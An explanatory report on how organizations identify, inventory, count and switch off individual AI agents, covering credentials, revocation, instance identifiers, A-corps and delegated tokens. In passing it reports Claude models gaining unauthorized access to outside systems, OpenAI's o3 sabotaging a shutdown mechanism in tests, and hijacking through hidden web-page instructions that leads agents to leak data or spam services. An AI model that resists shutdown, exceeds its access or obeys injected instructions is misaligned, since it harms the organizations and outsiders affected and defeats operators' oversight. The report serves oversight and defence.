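# Identifying, inventorying and switching off individual AI agents

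## What does it take to find and stop one AI agent?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose steps and carries them out through tools, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment system, with little supervision. Organizations use agents to write software, serve customers, watch for security problems and process paperwork. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent runs in a loop. It plans a step, takes it, checks the result and tries the next, until it has finished the task or needs a person, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent filing receipts from a business trip. If the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may detect that it lacks the cap amount and ask whether to fetch the expense policy before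 trying again, even though nobody wrote that step in advance.

An AI agent that chooses its own steps can make harmful choices. For example, Anthropic has published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. When something like this happens, someone has to stop the agent, preferably without stopping every other agent the organization uses. That requires an identifier for the agent, an inventory that includes it, a person responsible for it and a way to shut off only that agent. The methods come mostly from identity and access management, the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may use which systems. They fit agents imperfectly, partly because one agent combines components that several companies own.

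### The parts of an agent

In an agent that handles supplier invoices, for example, an AI model reads each invoice and decides what to do with it. This is usually a large language model that another company runs and that the agent reaches over the internet. On its own, the model only takes in material and returns text. A second program calls the model repeatedly and carries out the work between calls.

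When an invoice comes in, this program assembles a context, which is the material given to the model. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), the context can include the current session, the chat history, the user's preferences, long-term memory and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns a structured response, such as a request to look up a supplier's record. The program parses the response, runs the lookup, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The accounting system changes only when the program executes a request, so stopping the program works regardless of what the model would have returned next.

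Engineers often call this program a harness. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses the word for the layer around the model that coordinates tools, context, safety checks and saved sessions. Anthropic uses it for the instructions and guardrails, so a rule about "the harness" may have either meaning.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) treats instructions, memory and tools as the essential components of a stand-alone agent. The invoice agent's instructions set its role and limits: it must match each invoice to a known supplier and ask a person before changing bank details. Its memory carries facts from one invoice to the next, such as which cost account a supplier's bills usually go to. Its tools connect it to the mailbox, the accounting system and perhaps the bank. Two other parts matter just as much for stopping the agent: the machine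 it runs on and its credentials, which are the secrets or signed tokens that let an agent prove its identity or gain access to a service.

Credentials are easy to lose track of because the agent often does not have its own. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes how an agent in the cloud may inherit whatever authority its environment offers: keys in the machine's settings, the right to run commands, and access to internal networks. Elsewhere, a separate tool server holds the credentials. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, relies on such servers. According to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), they carry out actions on the agent's behalf in their own execution context. A bank that receives a request from one of these servers may then see only the server.

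An agent configuration is a stored recipe that fixes the model version, instructions, tools and permissions. An instance is one running copy, with its own context and history. In the coding system described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, for example, each subagent (an instance that another agent starts to do part of its work) begins as a short specification with a name, a description and instructions, and optionally a list of permitted tools and a different model. Every run from that specification starts with an empty context. One configuration can therefore produce many instances, so the number of agents in a company depends on whether one counts configurations or instances.

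### Who controls which part

These parts rarely belong to one party. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, describe a financial-compliance application in which one agent summarizes sensitive employee data and another finds supporting records. The company writes the control logic and adapts the model in-house. A model provider supplies the model itself, a cloud provider hosts the machines, and separate services supply fraud scores and regulatory knowledge. For the invoice agent, the division might look like this:

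| Part | In the invoice agent | Who usually controls it | What that party can shut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the invoice and picks the next step | Model provider | The customer's access, for every agent that depends on it |
| Program that runs the loop | Calls the model and executes its requests | Platform vendor or deploying organization | One run, or the whole agent |
| Instructions and memory | Matching rules, past invoices | Deploying organization | Nothing directly; edits change later behavior |
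| Tools | Mailbox, accounting system, bank connection | Tool providers | Requests that arrive with a given credential |
| Credentials | Tokens and keys for each tool | The deploying organization or the service that issued them | Access to that tool |
| Machine | A cloud server or an office computer | Cloud provider or deploying organization | Everything that runs on it |

The user, here a clerk who checks the agent's drafts, can usually do little more than correct or cancel a task. The operator is the person or organization that runs the agent and can stop it. Here the operator is the deploying company, though it may have to rely on the controls its vendors built.

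### From creation to the first bad payment

Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent* gives an example of how a commercial agent starts work. An administrator of Business Central, Microsoft's business-management software, picks a mailbox for the agent to monitor, chooses the employees who may supervise it and switches it on. The agent has its own user account, with only the permissions it needs to process invoices. But it also runs as a background task in the context of the employee who activated it, so an investigator may have to look for it under two names.

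Once active, the agent treats each PDF attachment as a separate task, according to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*. It extracts the details, identifies the supplier and drafts an invoice for a supervisor to check. If it cannot identify the supplier, it stops and asks, and any supplier record it creates stays blocked until a person unblocks it. It registers invoices but does not pay them.

Suppose a manufacturer builds a similar agent and registers it before it starts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the fields of the registration record: a unique identifier, an owner, an operator, a creation time, and the permitted users, environments and tools. Some fields are specific to agents, such as the memory stores, the right to create subagents and the thresholds above which a person must approve. The record also gives the agent's state: registered, active,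 suspended or retired.

At first the manufacturer's agent only writes drafts. Some months later the finance team connects it to the bank, without asking for a new approval, so that it can pay small invoices on its own. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends a new approval at this point, because a new tool expands what an agent can do even if nobody has changed its code.

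The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly by six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, includes an invented scenario about a procurement agent. An organization gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, uses it to gain the agent's privileges, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted agent's identity.

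### What the owner needs

The manufacturer learns of the problem when a supplier asks why it hasn't been paid. The money has gone to an account that no one recognizes. The bank's record of the transfer shows only the payment connection, which the invoice agent shares with the company's refund and travel expense agents.

The invoice agent's owner needs an identifier to tell it apart from the other two. An identifier is a unique string that refers to one agent at a stated level, such as configuration or instance. Microsoft gives every agent identity in Entra, its directory of accounts, such a string, along with a display name that can change. Its documentation gives the example of a company that deploys a sales assistant five times, once each for North America, South America, enterprise customers, smaller businesses and startups. All five appear to the administrator as "Sales Assistant Agents"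 because they come from one template, but each has its own identity. An administrator who knows the right string can disable one team's assistant and leave the other four running.

An identifier is of little use if nobody knows that the agent exists. An inventory is an organization's own list of the agents that run in or access its systems. A registry is a list that parties other than the operator can consult. The bank could look up the invoice agent in a registry, but not in the manufacturer's inventory. Usage varies, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call the internal list a trusted registry. They advise organizations to compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and to deny access to any agent or key that is missing from it. If the finance team had set up the invoice agent without telling anyone, it would be a shadow agent, one that runs without the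 organization's approval or record, and that comparison could expose it.

Somebody also has to decide whether to stop the agent. Stopping it delays payment to every honest supplier, and the IT department may not know what else depends on it. Microsoft lets organizations record a sponsor for each agent identity, a person or group who is accountable for the agent and whom security staff can contact in an incident. Having a sponsor on record may not be enough when several agents share the work. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that when one agent plans, another retrieves records and a third executes the payment, scattered logs can make it hard to determine which of them caused an error. A delegation chain records who authorized whom, from a person through an agent to its subagents, so it at least shows on whose authority each of them acted.

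None of this stops a payment. The owner also needs a switch that blocks this agent's payments without blocking others. Cancelling the shared payment connection would also halt refunds and travel expenses. Disabling the agent's user account might not stop its payments if a tool server holds the bank key.

### Why an account, a key or a model name falls short

In an emergency, people use an identifier they already have: the account the agent works under, the key it presents or the model it calls.

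A user account only distinguishes one user's AI systems from another's, as *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) observes. If an accountant runs three agents from one login, their actions appear in the same log. Agents also commonly work on the user's own computer through the user's own account, according to *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An agent can then impersonate its user, and the log may not show which of the two acted. Giving an agent its own account still doesn't separate its tasks. Microsoft allows one Payables Agent per company, and that agent may handle up to 500 invoices a day as separate tasks, so its account alone cannot show which task went wrong.

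An API key is a string that a program sends to a service to gain access. It shows that the sender has the key, but NIST points out that any person or program that obtains a static key can use it, and that keys often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. Several agents may also share one key, as the manufacturer's three do. A key also doesn't help an investigator follow an agent from the mailbox to the bank because, as Chan and colleagues note, API keys don't identify the same entity across different services.

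The model name is even less specific, since any number of agents can call the same model. It is also just text in a request, so an attacker can copy it. Chan and colleagues compare the identifier they propose to an aircraft's tail number, which, unlike a model name such as "Boeing 747", can be used to look up the maintenance and incident history of one airplane.

NIST wants organizations to give agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. It is less clear what such an identifier should refer to. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public whether an agent's identity data should stay fixed or last only for a task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organizational boundaries.

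### Removing access and ending the process

Revocation cancels an agent's credentials so that services refuse it. Termination ends the computing process that runs the agent. At least two products called "kill switches" work by removing access, although the name suggests termination. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, developed an Agent Kill Switch that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It blocks the credentials that the agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Okta, which sells identity software, uses the term for a manual procedure in which an administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorization server. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, but its existing tokens stay valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them separately.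 If the manufacturer's agent received a one-hour token at 2:00 and an administrator disabled the agent at 2:05 without revoking the token, the agent could keep making payments for another 55 minutes.

Disabling an agent's identity may also leave its process running. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* warns only that existing agents "might begin to fail" after an administrator disables identities. The program can still call the model, the model can still propose steps, and any tool with credentials from elsewhere still works. NIST adds that agents may find stray credentials and use them to gain further privileges.

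Termination has the opposite weakness, because it ends the run in progress but leaves the agent's configuration, account and keys in place. On ServiceNow, a platform for automating office work, an employee can cancel a running agent workflow from a menu, and an administrator can end the underlying transaction if the agent is stuck, as a post on ServiceNow explains. But the next email to the invoice mailbox would start a new instance with the same compromised tool, and an attacker who has copied the bank key no longer needs the agent. The manufacturer therefore needs both revocation and termination, and neither recovers money already transferred.

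Once the agent is stopped, the company can repair or retire it. In the meantime the agent is suspended, so it cannot act, and investigators keep its record. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) defines retirement as permanently removing the agent's identity and permissions, deleting its entries from every access list, and transferring or decommissioning any data it owned. A company that skips these steps leaves a lasting backdoor. It can delete the permissions and still keep the history as evidence. If it does neither, and the finance manager who set up the agent changes jobs while the agent still runs, the manufacturer has an orphaned agent, meaning one that continues after its responsible owner has left or its purpose has ended.

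## What counts as one agent?

Suppose a company gives each of its 200 employees an AI assistant that starts from the same configuration, written by the IT department. On a busy afternoon, each employee has three sessions open, and the assistant in each session has started four subagents to search files and draft replies. An auditor who asks how many agents the company runs could get four correct answers: 1 configuration, 200 employees' assistants, 600 open sessions, or 3,000 running copies (the 600 sessions plus their 2,400 subagents).

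### From the model down to the subagent

The coarsest unit is the model. The company's assistant may depend on a single model, but thousands of agents at other companies may depend on the same one. Chan and colleagues define a finer unit, the system, as a model together with the software that runs it and offers functions to users. By their definition, ChatGPT running on GPT-4 and ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 are different systems. A record about a system should be true regardless of what any particular user has typed. It might include the results of a safety test, but not an attacker's hijacking of one user's session.

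The agent configuration adds the company's own instructions, tools and permissions. A user's deployment is that configuration connected to one person's accounts and stored memory. The smallest units are instances, which here are the sessions and their subagents.

| Unit | Number in the example | What a record can show | Who might be at fault | What a stop would halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1, also used by others | Which agents have a flaw in common | Model developer | Every agent that calls the model, at any company |
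| System | 1, also used by others | Software version and test results | Vendor | Every customer's sessions |
| Agent configuration | 1 | Instructions, tools and permissions | Whoever wrote or approved them | All 3,000 running copies |
| User's deployment | 200 | Whose accounts and memory the agent uses | The employee, or whoever granted the access | 15 running copies |
| Session | 600 | What the agent read and did, in order | Whoever gave the instructions | 5 running copies |
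| Subagent | 2,400 | One delegated piece of work | Whoever the delegation chain leads back to | 1 running copy |

The numbers in the lower rows change by the minute. Most of the 3,000 copies will be gone by evening, while the configuration may last for years. The number of configurations can also change. If 40 employees each add their own standing instructions, the company arguably has 41 configurations instead of one.

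The number of computing processes is a poor guide to the number of agents, even though an operator can see processes and end them. Foster (2026) distinguishes the two in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." Operating systems use processes to isolate programs and share out computing resources, and nothing in that design refers to goals. An agent that works on a task for a month may go through dozens of processes. A platform could also run a session and its four subagents inside one process, so that ending that process would stop all five.

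### Chan and colleagues' definition of an instance

Chan and colleagues define an instance by its initial user and its context window, the material a model can draw on at one time. An instance is usually a chat session. They want a unit this small because two sessions on the same system can behave very differently. One user may have given unusual instructions, an attacker may have hijacked a session, or a session may malfunction. They also treat instances as causally independent unless the instances interact or affect something in common, such as a bank account. The company has 3,000 instances by this definition, because a user can be software and each subagent's user is the session that started it.

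Sessions don't always begin and end cleanly, so Chan and colleagues suggest rules for companies that run AI systems for users. A new chat gets a new identifier. They tentatively suggest keeping the old identifier if an employee closes a session on Friday and reloads it on Monday, because the earlier context and any incidents still help explain how the session behaves.

Regenerating an answer creates a new instance. A user who can continue from both the old answer and the new one has split the conversation into two branches, and neither necessarily affects the other. Each branch should have its own identifier and a link to their common ancestor. If all 200 employees did this once, the company would gain 200 instances without anyone opening a new chat.

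Users may also combine several instances into a composite, which gets a new identifier with links to its parts. The parts can go on running separately, so combining two instances can result in three. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a model on chosen examples, can change the behavior of every instance that later runs on the fine-tuned model, so Chan and colleagues recommend a new identifier for the whole system, again with a link to the original.

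These rules depend on what the host, the company running the system, can see. A user might write a program that sends questions to two hosted instances and merges their answers. The host would see two ordinary sessions, with no sign that they form a composite agent. A user can also paste an old conversation into a new chat, which carries over the context without linking the two chats. The host could look for similar text across a user's sessions, but that means inspecting private conversations, and Chan and colleagues think it may be appropriate only where the stakes are high.

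Their appendix defines an instance more generally, as beginning when a system loads for a user and including the history of interaction from then on. Under this definition, if someone copies one user's conversation so that a second user can continue it, the second user has a new instance. The definition also covers merging, as when a program makes two users' instances debate each other and returns the result to both.

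The general definition has limits too. An incident in one branch may be informative about another, even though neither caused the other's behavior. An ancestor's history may be useful to an investigator but too private to disclose. Two instances on the same chip could interfere with each other through programming errors or shortcuts in the arithmetic, in which case they wouldn't be fully independent. However, Chan and colleagues point out that the exact boundary matters less once the links exist. Whether a copied conversation is defined as a new instance or as one that includes everything before the copy, an investigator who follows the link finds the same history.

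### Memory, copying and replacement

The simpler definition leaves out memory, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the assistant saves notes about each employee's work and loads them into all of that employee's sessions. A false note from one session can then cause errors in the employee's other two, so for some purposes the three sessions are one agent.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) bases its definition on this kind of continuity. It defines a persistent agent as an identity record, a durable memory and a "body", which includes the agent's code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, harness, machine and chat are all replaceable. If the company's assistants worked this way, it would have 200 agents, however many sessions were open.

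The two approaches also differ on upgrades. If the company moves all 200 assistants to a new model, Zhao and Zhao would still count the same 200 agents. Chan and colleagues would change the system part of every identifier, because ChatGPT with a different model behind it is a different system. This is useful to a safety team, which needs to know that something new is running because tests of the old model may no longer apply. Zhao and Zhao's count is more useful for assigning responsibility. An employee's assistant keeps the same files, unfinished tasks and access to accounts, so the person responsible for it shouldn't be able to disown what it did before the upgrade.

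Zhao and Zhao moved an established agent between host machines and chat services, and from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude. Its identity record, memory, code version and task numbers survived. They demonstrate continuity of records and authority, which is most of what an inventory needs. They do not claim that the agent behaved the same way afterwards.

Copying is harder to deal with because both copies contain the same identifier. If someone copies an agent's directory to a second server, an inventory that goes by identifiers will list one agent where two are running. Zhao and Zhao try to prevent this during a planned move by "fencing" the old copy, which means that cooperating services reject its requests before the new copy takes over. This works only if both copies go through services that check which of them has authority. A stolen copy with its own working credentials can bypass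 that check, and stopping it requires revoking those credentials or using some other control at the services it uses.

Copies can also diverge. In *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI*, Pearson (2026) imagines a personal assistant, Spot, whose owner makes a copy for a sister. The copy keeps some memories of the first owner but loses access to that owner's email and calendar. Later the owner moves Spot to a new version of the model, while the sister keeps the copy on the old version and rewrites its instructions. Thousands of other people's agents use the same new model as Spot, and hundreds of those also have the same prompt added to correct the model's bad jokes.

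Pearson concludes that only the name has stayed constant, and that everything it names can change. Someone handling a fault can still often work out which agents it may affect. If the new model version is defective, the fault affects Spot and thousands of strangers' agents but not the sister's copy. If an attacker planted a false memory before Spot was copied, Spot and the copy may both have it, but the strangers' agents do not. A security team often does not need to settle the general question of whether Spot and the copy are "the same" if it knows what each inherited and when.

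Asking agents to identify themselves is an unreliable way to count them. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, installed 16 invented identities on each of three models. The agent gave its name in all 48 combinations when asked for it directly. When asked for four sentences about itself, it included its name in only 14 of the 48 answers, while 39 included the label of the software package that all the agents ran on. An investigator who relied on those descriptions could easily mistake many agents for one.

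### Thin and thick identification

The units so far have been technical, but *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) approaches the problem from liability law. In its hypothetical example, set in 2030, a household's Claude agent offers to speed up the internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service running on GPT-7, and works with a group of small Qwen agents and the household's Alexa. Some of these agents use an outside network-mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been connecting through a defense contractor's access point. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the Claude agent that approved the connection.

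Arbel and colleagues distinguish two tasks for an investigator. Thin identification connects an AI's action to a human who can answer for it, much as banks must verify who their customers are. Thick identification divides the AI agents into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals. By "goals" they mean only that a system behaves in ways that tend to bring about certain results. They take no position on whether it is conscious.

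Arbel and colleagues think thin identification is necessary but not enough. A store can be liable for an employee's violence if it was careless in hiring or supervision, but the law also punishes the employee, who is in the best position to prevent it. Likewise, the owner of an AI agent can't review every decision without losing the benefit of delegating, so Arbel and colleagues want penalties that affect the agent's own ability to reach its goals.

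A penalty of this kind has to reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess so that Betty can carry on. A court should treat them as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. The same problem can arise when an operator stops an agent. If five instances are working through the same task list, stopping one may leave the other four to finish the job.

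It is often unclear which instances share goals in this way. Arbel and colleagues describe six difficulties:

- A swarm of 18 Claude instances, the original and its 17 copies, could be one agent or 18.
- Agents built on different companies' models may cooperate so closely that the boundaries between models are beside the point.
- An agent may gradually receive new weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), new instructions and new context until nothing of the original remains, like the ship of Theseus.
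- Some instances exist for seconds and others for years, so one rule may not fit both.
- Someone copying an agent may take only the weights, or also its instructions, or the entire conversation, and it is unclear which copy then counts as the original.
- Outsiders can observe behavior but not goals, and two instances may behave alike for different reasons.

A little evidence suggests that models respond to information about their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Among models that already resisted shutdown, resistance increased when the prompt stated that the computer held the only copy of the model and that it would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The tests are weak support for that inference,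 since changing a prompt can alter a model's behavior for many reasons. They do suggest that the right unit to count as one agent may vary with the model and the situation.

### A company for each agent

Arbel and colleagues propose creating a legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, to avoid the counting problem. Identifiable humans would own it and AI agents would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. One AI manager would receive a secret digital key and could issue tokens with more limited permissions to other agents. In the household example, one instance might be allowed only to inspect network settings, while another could spend up to $100.

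The law would attribute every action taken under a valid credential to the A-corp. The A-corp could never argue in its defense that a subagent had exceeded its authority, because the subagent would not legally exist. A public record would connect each A-corp to its owners, which would achieve thin identification.

The argument about thick identification is more speculative. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve anything, and a court could take both from an A-corp that caused harm. Its AI manager would therefore have reason to give broad permissions only to agents that share its goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would lose their assets and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to act as coherent units, without anyone having to work out how many agents each one contains.

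In the example of the 200 employees, the number of agents under the law would then depend on how many A-corps the company registered. It could put all 3,000 running copies under one A-corp or create 200 A-corps. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registration and capital to discourage owners from creating one for every instance. But if those costs were low, a careless owner could assign each risky task to a separate A-corp with almost no money, leaving victims little to collect.

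Limited liability makes this worse. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that corporate law already struggles with owners who take risks at other people's expense, and that giving AI systems similar protection would worsen the problem. It adds that software already makes trades and negotiates contracts for people without legal personhood. Arbel and colleagues reply that owners would still lose what they had invested, and that courts could hold them personally liable if they underfunded an A-corp or used it to hide fraud. They are also willing to drop limited liability if it works badly, which would make their proposal much more like ordinary owner liability with better records.

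The penalties also might not deter an AI manager. Arbel and colleagues built a simulation in which language models adjust to changing legal incentives, but responding to stated payoffs in a simulation is easier than giving up a profitable fraud that might go undetected. The human owner could also withdraw all the A-corp's money as dividends, so that even a successful AI manager would gain nothing by obeying the law. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might find it worthwhile to pay their AI managers by letting them use some of the assets. An AI could also act lawfully while it accumulates resources and turn harmful later. They answer that assets in an A-corp are at least visible, so the state can seize them.

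Voluntary identification would also miss the agents that most need to be identified. Arbel and colleagues accept that fraudsters would present false credentials, that some businesses would prefer not to check credentials, and that a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never had the chance to check them. They therefore want the law eventually to require A-corps for agents that deal with the public.

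Argentina is considering a loosely similar idea. In May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill to create "non-human corporations" that AI agents could run. Unlike A-corps, which must have a human owner, these corporations could have no human shareholders. The most autonomous version would still need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, according to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026). President Javier Milei argues that a named legal entity is easier to regulate than unaccountable software. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that removing an accountable human creates a gap in liability. The bill had not become law by late September. Experts quoted that month in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio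 de impunidad artificial"* (2026) warned that it would turn the country into a "laboratory of artificial impunity".

An A-corp is too broad a unit to use in an emergency, whatever its merits for compensation, because cancelling its main key could stop every agent that acts for it. The records would identify a particular running copy only if the AI manager had issued a separate token to each copy.

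### Choosing a unit for the job

Suppose one of the company's 2,400 subagents opens a web page where an attacker has hidden instructions, and then emails the customer list to a stranger.

If the company keeps records only by configuration, its inventory is short and has a clear owner. But the security team can't tell which of the 3,000 copies sent the email, and it can only switch off the assistant for everyone. Records of individual instances would lead the team to the right subagent, but they would be close to useless as an inventory because nobody has time to review thousands of entries. Ending the subagent might not be enough, because the session that started it could start another with the same task.

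If the company had to choose one unit, the user's deployment would be the best compromise. A list of 200 deployments is manageable, and each has an employee who can answer questions about it. Suspending one deployment stops 15 of the 3,000 copies, or 0.5%. But if the configuration were at fault, the team would have to suspend all 200. The employee's record alone also wouldn't show which session opened the page.

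No single unit suits every purpose. The company needs to inventory configurations and deployments, because they last long enough for someone to review. To assign blame, it needs the instance's history, which shows what the subagent read and did, and then the delegation chain. Responsibility might lie with the attacker, the employee who asked for the search, or whoever allowed the assistant to email outsiders without approval.

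The right unit to stop is the smallest one that contains the whole fault. For example, an employee might have three sessions that share saved notes, and a subagent in one of them might read a web page containing hostile instructions. Stopping the subagent is enough if the instructions went no further. If the subagent passed them back in its report, the session has to stop, and if they reached the saved notes, all three sessions do. If any copy of the agent would have followed the same instructions, the fault is in the configuration or the model.

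The security team may not know at first how far the instructions have spread. If the subagent's record links to its session, the employee and its configuration, the team can stop one copy immediately and widen the stop as it learns more. But if the employee has pasted the conversation into a new chat, the hostile instructions are running again in a session with no link to the old one.

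## How can an agent carry an identifier that others can check?

One company's records link a subagent to its session and its user, but a bank or website that receives the subagent's request can't see those records. An outsider can tell one agent from another only if each agent sends an identifier with its requests and the outsider can check that the identifier is genuine.

### The proposal in *IDs for AI Systems*

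Chan and colleagues propose an ID with two parts, an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier has the form system:instance. A session with an office assistant might have the identifier "assistant-7:c41e", where "assistant-7" is shared by every session on that system and "c41e" belongs to this session alone. A website that receives two requests with this identifier can tell that they came from the same session, and that a request from "assistant-7:d902" came from a different session on the same system.

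Attributes are any other facts that might help someone decide how to deal with the instance. Chan and colleagues suggest an ID should at first include or link to the system's published documentation, a database of incidents involving that system, and the IDs of the instance's parents and children. An agent that runs for months could also have its own incident history.

Links between parent and child agents matter when one agent works through many others. In one of Chan and colleagues' scenarios, a user sets up an agent to run a telephone scam. The agent starts subagents with several deployers (organizations that run AI systems for users), and each subagent calls victims through a telephone company, which stores the subagent's ID with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police can follow the links from a call to the subagent, then to the original agent and the user, though they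 may need a warrant for the deployers' logs. The police can already trace callers through internet addresses, so Chan and colleagues claim only that IDs might save time in this case.

Their shutdown scenario is more convincing. A user's agent recommends things to watch and buy, and it gives its ID to the search engines, discussion forums and other services it contacts. Then it malfunctions, perhaps because it has read hostile instructions on a web page. Without the user noticing, it posts spam, overloads services with malformed requests and tries to hijack other agents. Each service blocks the agent and uses the information in the ID to notify the deployer. One complaint could be a misunderstanding, but several from unrelated services about the same ID suggest that the agent is at fault. The deployer investigates, and can shut down that agent and tell its user.

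Without IDs, a forum could still cancel the agent's API key and block its internet address. That would protect the forum, but the agent could move to services it hadn't used before, and nobody could easily tell that the forum's spammer and the search engine's faulty client were the same agent. The forum could also complain to the user, but the user may be careless or have many agents running in the background. Chan and colleagues therefore present IDs as a backup. They admit that a deployer might not respond to complaints, and that they don't know how much disruption such agents would cause.

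### Three ways to fake an identifier

A shop that receives an ID from a shopping agent can rely on it only if four conditions hold, according to Chan and colleagues:

- The ID that the shop received is the same as the one its author created.
- The claimed author really did create it.
- The ID belongs to the agent that presented it.
- The shop trusts the author, who will usually be the deployer.

An attacker can break the first condition by altering the ID on its way to the shop, for example by deleting a link to past incidents. Encrypted transport prevents this. TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, hides a message from anyone in between and lets the recipient detect changes.

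An attacker could forge a new ID and claim that a well-known deployer issued it. Encryption doesn't prevent this, but a digital signature lets the shop detect the forgery. The deployer signs each ID with a private key that nobody else has, and the shop checks the signature with the matching public key. The shop must also know that the public key belongs to the deployer, so a trusted third party may have to vouch for it, as certificate authorities do for websites.

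The attacker could instead copy a genuine ID and attach it to a different agent. The signature would still be valid, because the ID hasn't changed. Chan and colleagues suggest binding the ID to the agent's outputs. They point to C2PA, a standard for attaching verifiable statements about origin to images and other content. If the deployer signs each message together with the ID, the check will fail if an attacker moves the ID to another message. An attacker might still resend an old message, so for longer exchanges the deployer could also link each signed record to the one before it.

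These defenses don't satisfy the last condition, because a deployer can sign a false statement as easily as a true one. It can also make honest mistakes. Chan and colleagues point out that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the model's safety. A hijacked agent would also pass every check while following an attacker's instructions, because it is the real agent with its real ID. With a valid ID, a bank knows whom to contact about a payment, but not whether the payment is right. Chan and colleagues also worry that investigators might trust IDs too much and accuse an innocent user if someone had copied the ID of that user's agent. They advise against using an ID as the only evidence.

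### Signed tokens and workload identity

Companies mostly identify agents with tools built for other software. The most common is a signed token, a short block of data that a program presents when it asks a service for something. A typical token lists who issued it, who or what it is about, which service should accept it, what it permits and when it expires. An authorization server, run by the company or a vendor, creates and signs the token. The service checks the signature, confirms that the token is meant for it and hasn't expired, and allows only what the token permits.

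The expiry time limits the damage from theft, since a stolen 15-minute token soon stops working, whereas a stolen API key may work for years. But anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it until it expires, so a thief's agent can pass for the real one, as it could with a copied ID. NIST recommends DPoP, which ties a token to a private key. The agent signs a fresh proof with this key for every request, and a thief who has only the token can't produce one. NIST finalized its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse in September 2026 (NIST, 2026).

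An agent also needs a way to obtain its first token. If it has to present a password, somebody must store the password where the agent can read it, and an attacker may be able to read it too. Workload identity avoids this by checking the running program from outside. Booth and colleagues name SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running software, as one way to identify agents. Here is how it might work for the manufacturer's invoice agent:

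1. The agent starts and asks a SPIFFE service on the same machine for an identity.
2. The service checks facts that the agent can't easily fake, such as which system account the process runs under and which software package it came from.
3. If these match an entry that an administrator has registered, the service issues a short-lived certificate with a name such as "manufacturer/finance/invoice-agent".
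4. The agent uses the certificate to prove its identity to the authorization server, which issues a token.

The name in the certificate usually refers to the software, so ten copies of the invoice agent may all get the same name unless the company arranges otherwise. Engineers have not always been clear about whether a client identifier in OAuth, the most widely used standard for granting programs limited access, refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that participants discussed this ambiguity at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

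*Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity tied to verifiable facts, such as the signature of its current code and model, and checking those facts every time the agent performs a critical operation. If someone replaced the model between checks, the next check would fail. But it wouldn't necessarily detect that the agent had read hostile instructions on a web page, because reading them changes neither the code nor the model.

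### From a person to an agent to a subagent

Workload identity shows which program is making a request, but the service receiving it may also need to know who the program is acting for. Token Exchange, an extension to OAuth, lets a program trade the user's token for a new one that lists both the user and the program.

For example, Priya, an accounts clerk at the manufacturer, asks the invoice agent to process the morning's invoices. The company gives each run of the agent its own name, and this is run 4412.

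| Token | On behalf of | Who is acting | Who acted before | What it permits | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Priya | Priya | Nobody | Giving the invoice agent work | 60 minutes |
| B | Priya | Invoice agent, run 4412 | Nobody | Reading supplier records and drafting payments | 15 minutes |
| C | Priya | Subagent 4412-3 | Invoice agent, run 4412 | Reading one supplier's record | 5 minutes |

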